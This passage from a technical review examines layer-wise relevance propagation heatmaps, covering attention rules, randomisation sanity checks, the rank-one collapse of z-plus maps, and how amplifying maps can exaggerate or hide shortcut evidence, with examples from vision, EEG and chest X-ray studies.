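AttnLRP and the gamma rule did better than the exact alpha-beta rule on both localisation and pixel flipping. For ViT-B/16, the selected version of AttnLRP used a γ of 0.25 in the convolutional layer and 0.05 in the linear layers. According to the calculation above, such values strongly damp neurons whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and keep most of the negative evidence elsewhere. The gamma rule with γ = 2 favoured positive contributions more and was slightly less faithful than AttnLRP over the first 20% of pixels (6.64 against 6.43, where lower is better). It did better than AttnLRP on selectivity, another removal test (4.45 against 4.58).

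We can't credit all of AttnLRP's success to the small γ, because AttnLRP also handles attention differently from the routing game, and the case study didn't test it with γ set to zero. Its γ values are also much smaller than the 1,000 that suited Swin-V2-Tiny. The networks differ, but the implementations may matter more, because a rule that follows the sign of each neuron's sum doesn't need a huge γ to keep its denominators away from zero.

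The case study covers only images and leaves other kinds of data to future work, so its measurements don't establish whether a positive γ also improves faithfulness in language models. The benefit may be smaller for text, because a text heatmap gives each token one score, summed over hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and some of the noise may cancel in the sum. The argument for keeping negative evidence also applies strongly to text, where a word such as "not" can reverse the effect of another.

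The evidence for absLRP is mixed too. It led on the combined score that Vukadin and colleagues proposed but did poorly in their pixel-removal test on a vision transformer. Much of its lead may come from its contrastive starting point rather than from deleting negative shares.

### Squaring before averaging

Squaring appears to help in ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test and found that many popular methods, including SmoothGrad, did no better than a random ranking. Squared SmoothGrad, which squares each map before averaging, did much better than random.

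This looks like a success for amplification, because squaring favours large values. But squaring each map before averaging isn't the same as sharpening the average. The mean of the squares is the square of the mean plus the variance:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k R_k^2 = \bar{R}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

Suppose one pixel scores 0.5 in every noisy copy, and another alternates between +1 and −1. Ordinary SmoothGrad gives them 0.5 and 0. Squared SmoothGrad gives them 0.25 and 1, so the second pixel ranks first. The output is very sensitive to that pixel, but the effect changes direction, so ordinary averaging cancels it out.

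VarGrad, another method in the same study, supports this explanation. It uses only the variance, without the squared mean, and it also beat a random ranking. Squaring the finished SmoothGrad map would not change the order of the positive scores, so ROAR would remove those pixels in the same order as before. The improvement therefore comes from information that averaging discards, not from contrast. Like any ROAR result, it describes a retrained network, not the original one.

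### Attention can matter more

In a transformer, part of the error in a heatmap comes from the attention layers, where choosing a different γ or temperature may not help. An attention layer computes each token's output as a weighted average of values from all the tokens, using weights that a softmax computes from the input. LRP was designed for neurons with fixed weights. An attribution method for transformers must either treat the attention weights as fixed and pass relevance only through the values, or also pass some back through the softmax. *AttnLRP* (2024) takes the second approach. It also points out that methods based only on attention can leave checkerboard patterns in the maps.

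For example, two tokens might have values of 4 and 2 and equal attention weights of 0.5, which gives an output of 3. If we treat the weights as fixed, the tokens receive relevance of 2 and 1. But if we remove the first token, the softmax gives all the weight to the second and the output falls to 2. Removing the second token instead raises the output to 4. The tokens' effects are therefore +1 and −1, so the map has the wrong sign for the second token. The z-plus rule wouldn't change this, because both contributions are positive. A fractional amplifier with a factor of 2 and a threshold above half the maximum would turn the scores into 4 and 1, which are no closer to the tokens' actual effects.

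Multiplication causes another difficulty. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) illustrates it with the function

$$y = x_1 x_2 x_3$$

A network can calculate this product by multiplying the first two inputs and then the third, or by multiplying the last two and then the first. If every multiplication splits its relevance equally between its two factors, the results depend on the order:

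| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(x_1 x_2)\, x_3$ | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one of the inputs to zero has the same effect on the output. The extra relevance for one input reflects only how the programmer arranged the calculation. Squaring the scores would turn its 2-to-1 advantage into a 4-to-1 advantage.

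The paper shows that AttnLRP's rule for such products has this flaw, and confirms it in linear attention layers. It also tests an older version of LRP that passes relevance only through the values, and finds that skipping the softmax brings the scores closer to the effects of leaving out one token at a time. This seems to conflict with the results on ViT-B/16, where AttnLRP had the best pixel-flipping scores even though it propagates through the softmax. However, the two tests measure different things. Leave-one-out removes one token while all the others are present, whereas pixel flipping keeps removing pixels until much of the evidence is gone.

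The tuned version in the routing-game study holds the attention weights fixed. Using the ordinary gradient through the attention block instead lowered the share inside the mask from 0.711 to 0.624. The temperature sweep moved the share three times as far, so amplification influenced localisation more than the attention rule did in this study. For faithfulness, nobody has yet varied the attention rule and the amount of amplification separately on the same model. When two transformer maps differ in both, we therefore can't tell which one caused a difference in faithfulness.

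## Do the cleaned maps still depend on what the model learned?

Pixel flipping and the other removal tests change the image and leave the network unchanged. In a randomisation test, the researcher instead replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the heatmap changes. A network with random weights can't tell a boat from a dog, so if its map looks the same as the trained network's map, the trained network's map can't be showing what it learned about boats.

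### Replacing the weights from the top down

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the cascading version, they randomised the output layer first, then the layer below it as well, and so on until no learned weights remained. They made a new heatmap at every stage and compared it with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others.

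They measured similarity with rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and with SSIM, which measures how closely two images match in local brightness and structure. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the weights did. The Guided Backpropagation maps did not appear to change at all, partly because of a bug in the code. A later study found the bug, which had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random, but confirmed that the method's maps do not depend on the last layers.

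Gradient times input, the basic rule in a ReLU network, gave mixed results when the weights of an Inception v3 network were randomized. After several blocks had random weights, the map still showed the shape of a small bird, and the absolute scores still ranked the pixels similarly. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying by the pixel values copies some of the picture into the map whatever the weights are, especially if the background is zero, as it is around handwritten digits. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some published heatmaps.

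In a companion test, networks were trained on shuffled training labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a digit, although the networks had learned nothing general about digits.

Applying a fractional amplifier to a finished map can't change a rank correlation, for the same reason it can't change a pixel-flipping score. The randomisation results below are therefore about rules that alter the backward pass.

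### Why the z-plus rule forgets the last layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a mathematical reason why many clean maps fail the test. Under the z-plus rule, each layer multiplies the relevance from above by a matrix $Z_l^+$ of shares. The whole backward pass is a product of these matrices:

$$R = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \, v$$

Here $v$ is the relevance at the top, which depends on the class, and $Z_1^+$ belongs to the layer nearest the pixels. No share is negative, and each column sums to 1 if no relevance goes to biases.

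Take a network with two pixels, two hidden neurons in the lower layer and two in the upper layer:

$$Z_1^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z_2^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z_1^+ Z_2^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.68 & 0.52 \\ 0.32 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose "cat" puts all its relevance on the first upper neuron and "dog" puts all its relevance on the second. One layer down, the cat's relevance is split 0.7 to 0.3 and the dog's 0.3 to 0.7. At the pixels, the cat's map is (0.68, 0.32) and the dog's is (0.52, 0.48). Over these two layers, the difference in the first entry has shrunk from 1 to 0.4 to 0.16. After ten such layers it would be about 0.0001, and the two maps would be nearly identical.

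The shrinkage happens because every column of the product is a weighted average of the columns of $Z_1^+$, so it must lie between them. Each further matrix takes averages of averages. In the limit, all columns point in the same direction, and the product has rank one:

$$Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots \to c\,\gamma^T, \qquad c\,\gamma^T v = (\gamma^T v)\, c$$

Because $\gamma^T v$ is a single number, the upper layers and the choice of class can change only the map's overall brightness or sign. Its shape is always $c$, which depends on the image and the layers near the pixels. Sixt and colleagues prove this for infinite sequences of non-negative matrices that converge, provided that the limit has no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns (non-negative columns are orthogonal when they share no inputs).

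Real networks have finitely many layers, so the theorem doesn't determine how far a given map collapses. In a simulation, the product of random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16 converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones because each neuron takes input from only a small window of the image. If each window covers a single position, the map collapses separately at each position and keeps its coarse layout.

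This differs from the bounds that Binder and colleagues later derived for alpha-beta maps, which don't depend on the model's weights. Those bounds limit the size of the scores, not their pattern.

### Negative shares help, but often too little

The theorem doesn't cover α = 2, β = 1, because its matrices contain negative shares. A rough calculation suggests when these maps will collapse too. Suppose each neuron has $n$ equally strong inputs, half of them positive and half negative, in a random arrangement. Its positive shares are then $2(1+\beta)/n$ and its negative shares $-2\beta/n$. If two relevance patterns have the same total, one layer of such neurons multiplies the size of their difference by about

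$$\frac{1 + 2\beta}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Setting | 64 inputs | 512 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| α = 5, β = 4 | 1.13 | 0.40 |

Larger values of β preserve more of the difference between classes, but the difference still shrinks in a wide layer because the positive and negative shares average out. However, trained weights aren't random, and a few dominant inputs would make $n$ effectively smaller.

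The experiments by Sixt and colleagues fit this pattern. The researchers used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on small photographs, with 200 validation images. To measure the collapse directly, they placed two random relevance patterns at the top of a network, passed both down, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine of 1 means that the two patterns have become the same apart from scale.

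The cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the methods, including α = 2, β = 1. The z-plus rule was among the fastest to converge, and its median cosine was within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network. With α = 5, β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier.

Only the basic rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference image, and it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as relevance passes back toward the input. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing and changed nothing else, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence that separating the signs causes the convergence.

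Rectified Gradient, with its filter set at the recommended 98th percentile, also failed. The matrix theorem can't explain this, because the filter passes or blocks signals depending on the signals themselves, so the backward pass isn't a fixed matrix product.

The collapse is also visible in finished maps. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues made z-plus maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" and rescaled both to 0 to 1. The L1 norm of the difference (the sum of its absolute values) was 0.000371. Across the test images, the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was very close to 1 for the methods that converged, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. The methods split into the same two groups when the researchers randomised the weights from the top down. For the z-plus rule, a random last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the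 entire map, so they also compared the original map with the negative of the new one and kept the higher similarity.

People may have overlooked the problem because most benchmark photographs contain one labelled object, which such a map will usually mark anyway.

### Putting the class back into the map

LRP users had noticed that some maps barely depended on the class, and had two main remedies. One is a composite, which keeps the alpha-beta rule out of the fully connected layers. Sixt and colleagues tested composites with α = 1 and α = 2. On VGG-16, the maps changed when the top layers were randomized, but mostly in the brightness of whole regions. The fine detail within a region stayed the same, because the collapse starts again in the layers that use the alpha-beta rule.

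Composites helped less on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Just below it, the network averages over all positions, so every position starts with the same relevance pattern. The next layers work on a 7-by-7 grid, where a few 3-by-3 windows cover almost all of it. The maps therefore collapsed across the whole image.

The other remedy is contrastive LRP, which Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed in 2018. They make one z-plus map for the class and another for all the other classes, scale each to sum to 1, subtract the second from the first and keep only the positive values. In the two-pixel example, subtracting the dog's map from the cat's leaves (0.16, −0.16), so the contrastive map marks only the first pixel for "cat" and only the second for "dog".

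There is good evidence that the difference contains useful information about the class. Using it greatly improved localisation on the photo mosaics of Vukadin and colleagues, and the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop did better in the pointing game.

Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction removes only the part that all classes share and doesn't stop the collapse. After ten layers of the example, the remaining difference would be 0.0001, but plotting software would stretch it to full brightness, so a reader couldn't tell from the picture whether the two classes had differed by 16% or 0.01%. The stretch would also magnify small numerical errors.

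Gu and colleagues attributed the weak class dependence to how LRP handles ReLU and pooling units. Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation, and their DeepLIFT experiment supports them.

### Noise can pass the test

In their 2022 paper on randomisation tests, Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanations, but they object to ranking methods by how much the explanations change. Their objection started from a conflicting result in their occlusion experiment, where Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants beat the gradient-based methods that did best under randomisation.

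One problem is the similarity score. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. The first theorem in the paper holds the average brightness of the patches fixed and assumes that their covariance isn't negative. The expected similarity is then lowest for patches with zero covariance, such as independent random noise. The supplement gives similar proofs for rank correlation and for the squared error between normalised maps.

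Noise can therefore hide a complete failure. Suppose a map has a variance of 1 and doesn't change when the weights become random. With $C = 0.01$, the factor is 1. If we add independent noise with a variance of 9 to each map, the covariance stays at 1, but each variance rises to 10. The factor falls to 2.01/20.01, or 0.10. This makes the map look sensitive to the weights, although its non-random part still doesn't change.

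This puts clean maps at a disadvantage. Gradients in deep networks vary almost like noise, so gradient maps can get excellent scores partly because they are noisy. In the experiments, the squared error for the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2, which is what two unrelated maps averaging zero would give.

### Strong activations survive randomisation

The other objection is that a good map shouldn't change completely. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, so the pixel should have no relevance before or after randomisation. Binder and colleagues illustrated this by randomising everything above layer 12 of VGG-16 with five different seeds. In LRP maps with a varying γ, faces, fingers and the outline of a fish stayed visible, while grass, skin and the surface of a lake stayed blank. The activations at layer 12 already showed a similar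 pattern.

Their second theorem extends the argument to pixels that do matter. Suppose a neuron has some strong inputs and some weak ones, and every strong input is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. Now draw its weights at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the strong inputs' total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak inputs contribute at least as much in total is at most

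$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{n_{\text{weak}}}}\right)$$

With equal numbers of strong and weak inputs and $K = 10$, this probability is about 3%. Regions with strong activations will therefore usually still dominate the output of a network whose upper layers are random, so its map should still mark them. The guarantee weakens when there are many weak inputs, and the probability rises to 25% with 100 weak inputs for every strong one. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found them fairly low, but the theorem covers only one neuron at a time.

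Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, add to the effect. When the researchers randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP map also stayed much the same. The part of the map passing through the randomised weights changed a lot, but the larger part passing through the skip connection did not. A map that changed completely would have misrepresented a network that had mostly kept its output. This argument justifies a stable map when a single layer is randomised, but not after a full cascade, which destroys the output.

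These objections explain why similarity after randomisation needn't be zero, but they do less to explain why the cat and spaniel maps are so similar, since both came from one trained network with all its weights intact. Some overlap is natural because the two classes share the same activations, but the network gives them different scores, and the z-plus maps show almost none of that difference.

The occlusion results don't resolve this difficulty either. In a photograph with one main object, a map of whatever activates the lower layers can highlight regions where blurring reduces the class score, even if the map would be the same for every class.

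*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more charitably, as showing the input information that the network used rather than scoring the inputs. They could then be used to find what information was available to the decision, but readers could no longer treat brightness as a measure of importance. In their checklist, Sarpong and Commey still list failed sanity checks as the typical weakness of methods that modify the backward rules.

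Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test to address some of these criticisms. Their smooth version averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image before comparing them, so that random speckle counts for less. Their efficient version randomises the whole network once and measures how much the map's complexity rises, rather than comparing maps, assuming that an explanation of a random network should be less orderly. But complexity depends on the sizes of the scores, so sharpening a finished map can change the result without making the map depend more on the weights. A rise in complexity also doesn't show that the map distinguishes one class from another.

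### Different paths can lead to the same map

*Playing the Network Backward* describes a routing game in which a token moves from the output to the input along a random path, which lets us examine how relevance travels before it reaches the pixels. The heatmap shows only where the paths end, so two networks could send the token along quite different paths and still produce similar maps.

To compare the paths themselves, the researchers use the Hellinger distance. If $\Pi_A(\zeta)$ and $\Pi_B(\zeta)$ are the probabilities of a path $\zeta$ in two networks, the distance is

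$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_\zeta \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

It is 0 if every path has the same probability in both networks and 1 if the networks have no path in common. A large network has too many paths to list, but one backward pass can compute the sum layer by layer.

The cat and dog in the matrix example have no paths in common, but their maps are similar. The cat's paths all start at the first upper neuron and the dog's at the second, so $H = 1$. Adding up the paths that end at the same pixel gives the maps (0.68, 0.32) and (0.52, 0.48), and the distance between them is only 0.12 by the same formula.

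Randomising ViT-B/16 produced a similar disagreement. The exact alpha-beta map with α = 2, β = 1 kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of any method tested on that network. The version tuned for localisation, with its lower temperature, kept 0.450, so sharpening barely affected this result. But the path distance rose to nearly 0.956, the distance between two separately randomised versions of this model. That baseline is below 1 because some paths end early at inactive neurons in both networks. Without those paths, it is practically 1.

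Although the paths had changed almost completely, the map had not, so the information was lost in the projection from paths to pixels. This fits the rank-one argument well, since a product close to rank one sends almost any pattern in the upper layers to the same pattern of pixels. Across individual images, path distance and map similarity were also only weakly correlated, never more strongly than 0.19 in either direction at a matched stage of partial randomisation.

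Part of the 0.454 correlation may come from the trained normalisation layers, the position embeddings and the weights that produce the attention scores and values, all of which the "fully" randomised transformer kept. The correlation also does not account for signs, which changed first in the original experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. The ranking of methods differed on other networks. On VGG-16, the epsilon rule had the highest rank correlation, at 0.341, compared with 0.299 for the exact alpha-beta rule.

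A large path distance is also less remarkable because different photographs already produce large distances in the same trained network. On ViT-B/16, the average is 0.789 for two photographs of the same class and 0.882 for two of different classes. On VGG-16 it is 1.000 in both cases, so the distance doesn't distinguish same-class pairs from different-class pairs there. The distance also ignores α and β, because it compares where the paths go and not how much each one counts. *Playing the Network Backward* accepts that the map still fails the test, and that a change in the hidden paths doesn't make such a map suitable for debugging a model.

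### Sensitivity and faithfulness come apart

The same study measured pixel flipping for the same versions of these methods, so we can compare the two kinds of test directly on ViT-B/16. In the table, a rank correlation near zero means the map changed with the weights, and a lower pixel-flipping score means the map was more faithful.

| Method | Rank correlation after randomisation | Pixel flipping, first 20% |
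| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | −0.003 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.010 | 7.02 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 2 | 0.027 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.124 | 6.43 |
| Tuned routing game | 0.450 | 7.48 |
| Exact alpha-beta rule | 0.454 | 6.97 |

The plain gradient passed the randomisation test almost perfectly but had the worst pixel-flipping score. The exact alpha-beta rule came last on randomisation but beat both the gradient and SmoothGrad on pixel flipping. So passing the randomisation test is no evidence that a map ranks the pixels well, as we would expect if random noise can pass. The gamma rule did well on both tests, so favouring positive contributions doesn't always make a map insensitive to the weights.

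If a method fails the randomisation test, users can claim less from its maps. A z-plus map may correctly show that the network responded to an animal's face, and covering the face may well lower the score. But if the map for "spaniel" is the same, the map can't explain why the network answered "cat" rather than "spaniel". Users can check this without randomising anything by making a second map for the runner-up class. The comparison is best made before any subtraction or rescaling, which can make a tiny difference look large.

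## When does amplification strengthen a spurious signal or hide a real one?

Amplification can make a strong mark in a heatmap look more important than it was to the network. It can also make real evidence fade if that evidence comes from many weak pixels.

### Strengthening marks the network did not use

A strong mark in the background may correctly show what the network uses. The copyright watermark in the horse photographs was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but not reliably elsewhere. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the nickname for relying on shortcuts, Clever Hans, to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces. If a network relies on a shortcut, amplification makes the shortcut easier to spot but exaggerates its share of the relevance. Amplification also does this for marks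 that come only from the attribution method.

Telling these cases apart requires a network whose correct heatmap is known. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, built such a test for geoscience, where networks often look for shapes in maps. They trained a convolutional network on 450,000 images of 65 by 65 pixels, each with some circular and some square frames on a blank background. The network had to decide which kind of frame covered more pixels, and it was right on 99% of new images. The task determines the correct attribution. If the answer is "squares", it is positive for every pixel of a square frame, negative for every pixel of a circular frame, and zero for blank pixels.

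In one image, two squares covered 270 pixels and a circle covered 180. The z-plus rule gave all three frames positive relevance and the blank area none. If the mask includes every frame, that is perfect localisation, but the circle has the wrong sign. These are the approximate correlations with the true attribution in the example images:

| Rule | Correlation with the truth |
| --- | --- |
| Z-plus throughout | 0.1 to 0.2 |
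| Basic rule | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Composite with z-plus | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Composite with z-plus and flat lowest layer | 0.7 |

The wrong sign is enough to explain the z-plus result. A map with 1 on every frame pixel and 0 elsewhere would have a correlation of 0.19 with the truth for this image. Amplification can't help because it keeps every sign. The composite probably does well because it uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers, where the network presumably weighs circles against squares. Mamalakis and colleagues found the same order across many images, with the composite best and the z-plus rule worst.

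They also created false edges by subtracting 1 from every pixel and adjusting the first layer's biases so that the network's predictions stayed the same. This changed the frame pixels from 1 to 0. Most of the LRP maps then marked the outlines of the frames and left their bodies blank, because an input of zero contributes nothing. The composite with a flat lowest layer, which ignores pixel values there, gave the same map as before. Amplifying one of the outline maps would strengthen the false impression that the network detects edges, although it still computes the same function. Amplification would also strengthen a spike caused by a near-zero denominator.

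### Pixels that help the network but say nothing about the class

Some background pixels are harder to classify as real or spurious. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) studies suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the class but help a model remove unwanted variation from other inputs. In the paper's example, a model can use a patch of background that shows how bright the scene is to correct the brightness of the object.

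Suppose pixel 1 contains the object's signal plus the lighting, and pixel 2 contains only the lighting. A network that subtracts pixel 2 from pixel 1 recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 1 and pixel values are centred on zero, the contributions are:

| Lighting | Pixel 1 (object) | Pixel 2 | Where α = 1, β = 0 puts the relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +5 | +6 | −5 | All on pixel 1 |
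| −5 | −4 | +5 | All on pixel 2 |

The network does the same subtraction in both rows and gives the same output, but the rule moves all the relevance from the object to the background when the light changes. The map in the first row is clean only because of the lighting.

Clark and colleagues count relevance on pixel 2 as a false positive, because they require an important feature to be associated with the class. They also argue that faithfulness tests can't settle whether it is a mistake, since relevance on suppressors also scores well on those tests. That is a good reason not to treat a faithful heatmap of a medical scan as a list of symptoms. But for someone debugging the network, the map should include pixel 2, because the network would fail if the light on the background stopped matching the light on the object.

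Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on 64-by-64-pixel images of T-shaped or L-shaped blocks against white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes nearby background pixels vary together with the noise under the shape, so those pixels can act as suppressors. In most cases the maps matched the shapes less well on smoothed noise than on white noise. When the shapes could move and rotate, a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network matched them better than nearly every method on smoothed noise. The shapes were unusually conspicuous in that task, which may have helped the filter, but the result still makes a neat outline weak evidence that a map reflects the network. The study ran LRP only with its software's default settings, so it can't show which alpha-beta setting works best.

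A suppressor can't be identified by the size of its contribution, which may be nearly as large as the object's, as in the table. Removing it requires information that a single heatmap doesn't contain. PatternLocal, the method introduced in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025), starts with a simple linear model that imitates the network near one input, then converts that model's weights into a description of how the inputs vary with the prediction. In the two-pixel example, this description would assign pixel 2 a value of zero, because the lighting doesn't vary with the output. PatternLocal reduced false positives on the XAI-TRIS images.

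### Hiding evidence that many pixels share

Now suppose a classifier's output is 10. Sixty background pixels contribute 0.1 each, and four object pixels contribute 1 each, so the classifier takes 60% of its evidence from the background. The original map is exactly right:

| Map | Background total | Object total | Background share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Values above half the maximum doubled | 6 | 8 | 43% |
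| All values squared | 0.6 | 4 | 13% |

Squaring the map makes the classifier appear to rely on the object instead of the background, although removing the background would lower the output by 6 and removing the object would lower it by only 4. Even raising the values to the power 1.2 brings the background below half of the total relevance. Squaring would raise localisation from 40% to 87%, and pixel flipping would give every row the same score.

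Squaring the same numbers can also produce the opposite mistake. If the four strong pixels belong to a watermark and the sixty weak ones to a horse, a classifier that relies mostly on the horse appears to rely almost entirely on the watermark.

A measure based on averages can also miss weak, widespread evidence, even without amplification. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the importance of context by dividing the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. The original map above would score 0.1 (0.1 divided by 1), which suggests a classifier focused on the object.

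The researchers' neural network had learned a background shortcut for aeroplanes despite its low context score for that class. The network needed square images, so they had extended each photograph by copying the pixels along its border. In aeroplane photographs, this often left strips of plain blue at the top and bottom, which the network used to identify aeroplanes. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

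They found the strips with spectral relevance analysis, which shrinks every heatmap to a coarse grid, groups similar maps, and shows the groups to a person. The grid was 20 by 20, and each cell held the sum of the relevance inside it, which suits weak evidence spread over many pixels. In an image of 227 by 227 pixels, a cell covers about 130 pixels, so a cell with relevance of 0.1 at every pixel outweighs a cell with 1 at a single pixel and 0 elsewhere by 13 to 1. Squaring the map first would shrink that ratio to 1.3 to 1.

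Lapuschkin and colleagues found these shortcuts with ordinary LRP rules. They found the blue strips in the neural network using α = 2, β = 1 in every layer, a rule that keeps negative contributions. They found the watermark in the older Fisher vector model using the basic rule in the classifier, the epsilon rule in the step that summarises image features, and the flat rule to reach the pixels. None of these three rules favours positive contributions.

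For networks that played Atari games, researchers used α = 1, β = 0, except in the lowest layers, where they used a rule that distributes relevance by squared weights. Without that rule, the black parts of the screen would have received no relevance because their value is zero. In the game Breakout, most of the relevance was on the ball, but a weak, even glow also surrounded the bricks that the network was targeting. Squaring the relevance values would have nearly erased that clue to the network's strategy.

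In Pinball, the flippers received no relevance, and the network turned out to play entirely by nudging the table. The missing relevance was informative, but it wouldn't have been if a filter had already deleted the weak values. The stroke study raised a similar concern about the information in weak signals, but its coverage measure couldn't test it.

### A shortcut in brain recordings

A heatmap is harder to judge by eye when the input isn't a picture. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, applied LRP to LaBraM, a transformer pretrained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They used rules equivalent to the epsilon rule in the transformer layers and a mild gamma rule (γ = 0.25) in the early convolutional layers.

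One task was to tell whether a person was closing, or imagining closing, the left or right fist. A target appeared on the corresponding side of a screen, so eye movements could reveal the answer. Networks that did little better than chance on new people had most of their relevance on electrodes near the eyes. Two of five fine-tuned networks reached more than 70% accuracy, and their relevance was on electrodes at the sides of the head. Those electrodes looked more plausible but were closer to areas linked with eye and face movements than to the hand area, so even the successful networks may have used the wrong signal.

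The researchers then trained 20 new networks without ten suspected electrodes and 20 with all of them. Median balanced accuracy was 53% without the ten and 73.6% with them (chance is 50%). Networks trained on only the ten averaged 63.5%, almost as high as the 66.4% average for networks trained on all 64. Those ten electrodes therefore carry much of the usable information, but the researchers chose them generously, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from also removing nearby hand signals. Retraining doesn't show what the original networks used.

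They ran a version of pixel flipping on their best original network, replacing electrodes with an average signal and measuring how far the output moved towards neutral. LRP maps of individual recordings scored 0.804, gradient times input 0.340 and a random order 0.052. A single LRP map averaged over all recordings scored only 0.393. Averaging made the pattern readable but removed much of the information that distinguished one decision from another.

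Moderate relevance is easy to overlook. In a second task, predicting how excited a person felt, a statistical test across 15 networks picked out a group of three electrodes on the left side that the researchers hadn't noticed in the maps. One of them, CP5, typically had 56% as much relevance as the strongest electrode. Squaring would reduce that to 31%, making it even easier to miss. Nobody tested whether removing this group changes the predictions, and the networks were only about 55% accurate, so the finding needs follow-up. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues warn that such maps are ambiguous and that reading them by eye invites bias.

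### Changing the model instead of the map

If a network relies on the background, cleaning its heatmap won't stop it. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, use heatmaps to change the network itself. During training, their ISNet makes an LRP map of each image, compares it with a mask of the object, and penalises relevance outside the mask, whether positive or negative. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, write the training loss as

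$$L = (1-P)\,L_C + P\,L_{\mathrm{LRP}}$$

Here $L_C$ is the usual classification loss, $L_{\mathrm{LRP}}$ is the penalty on background relevance, and $P$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. After training, the network doesn't need masks or heatmaps.

To test it, the researchers added a small shape to the background of dog photographs, with a different shape for each of three breeds. They then tested the networks with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with shapes that pointed to the wrong breed. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. GAIN is another method that trains on heatmaps, but it uses Grad-CAM.

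| Network | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard classifier | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| GAIN | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |

With misleading shapes, the standard classifier got only 10 of 201 photographs right. Editing its heatmaps until only the dogs remained would not change that score. ISNet scored the same whatever the shapes were, and about as well as a standard classifier trained without the shapes (0.556). GAIN shows that training on heatmaps doesn't guarantee that a network will ignore the shapes. Once a network has been rewarded for a clean map, the map is no longer independent evidence, so we have to test the network's behaviour.

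The more realistic test used chest X-rays. Public collections often take their images of healthy and sick patients from different hospitals, so a network can learn to recognise the hospital. Some hospitals leave letters or other marks on the film, but the cue can also be spread over the image. Bassi and colleagues cite a study in which the source of an X-ray could be identified even after the lungs were removed from the image.

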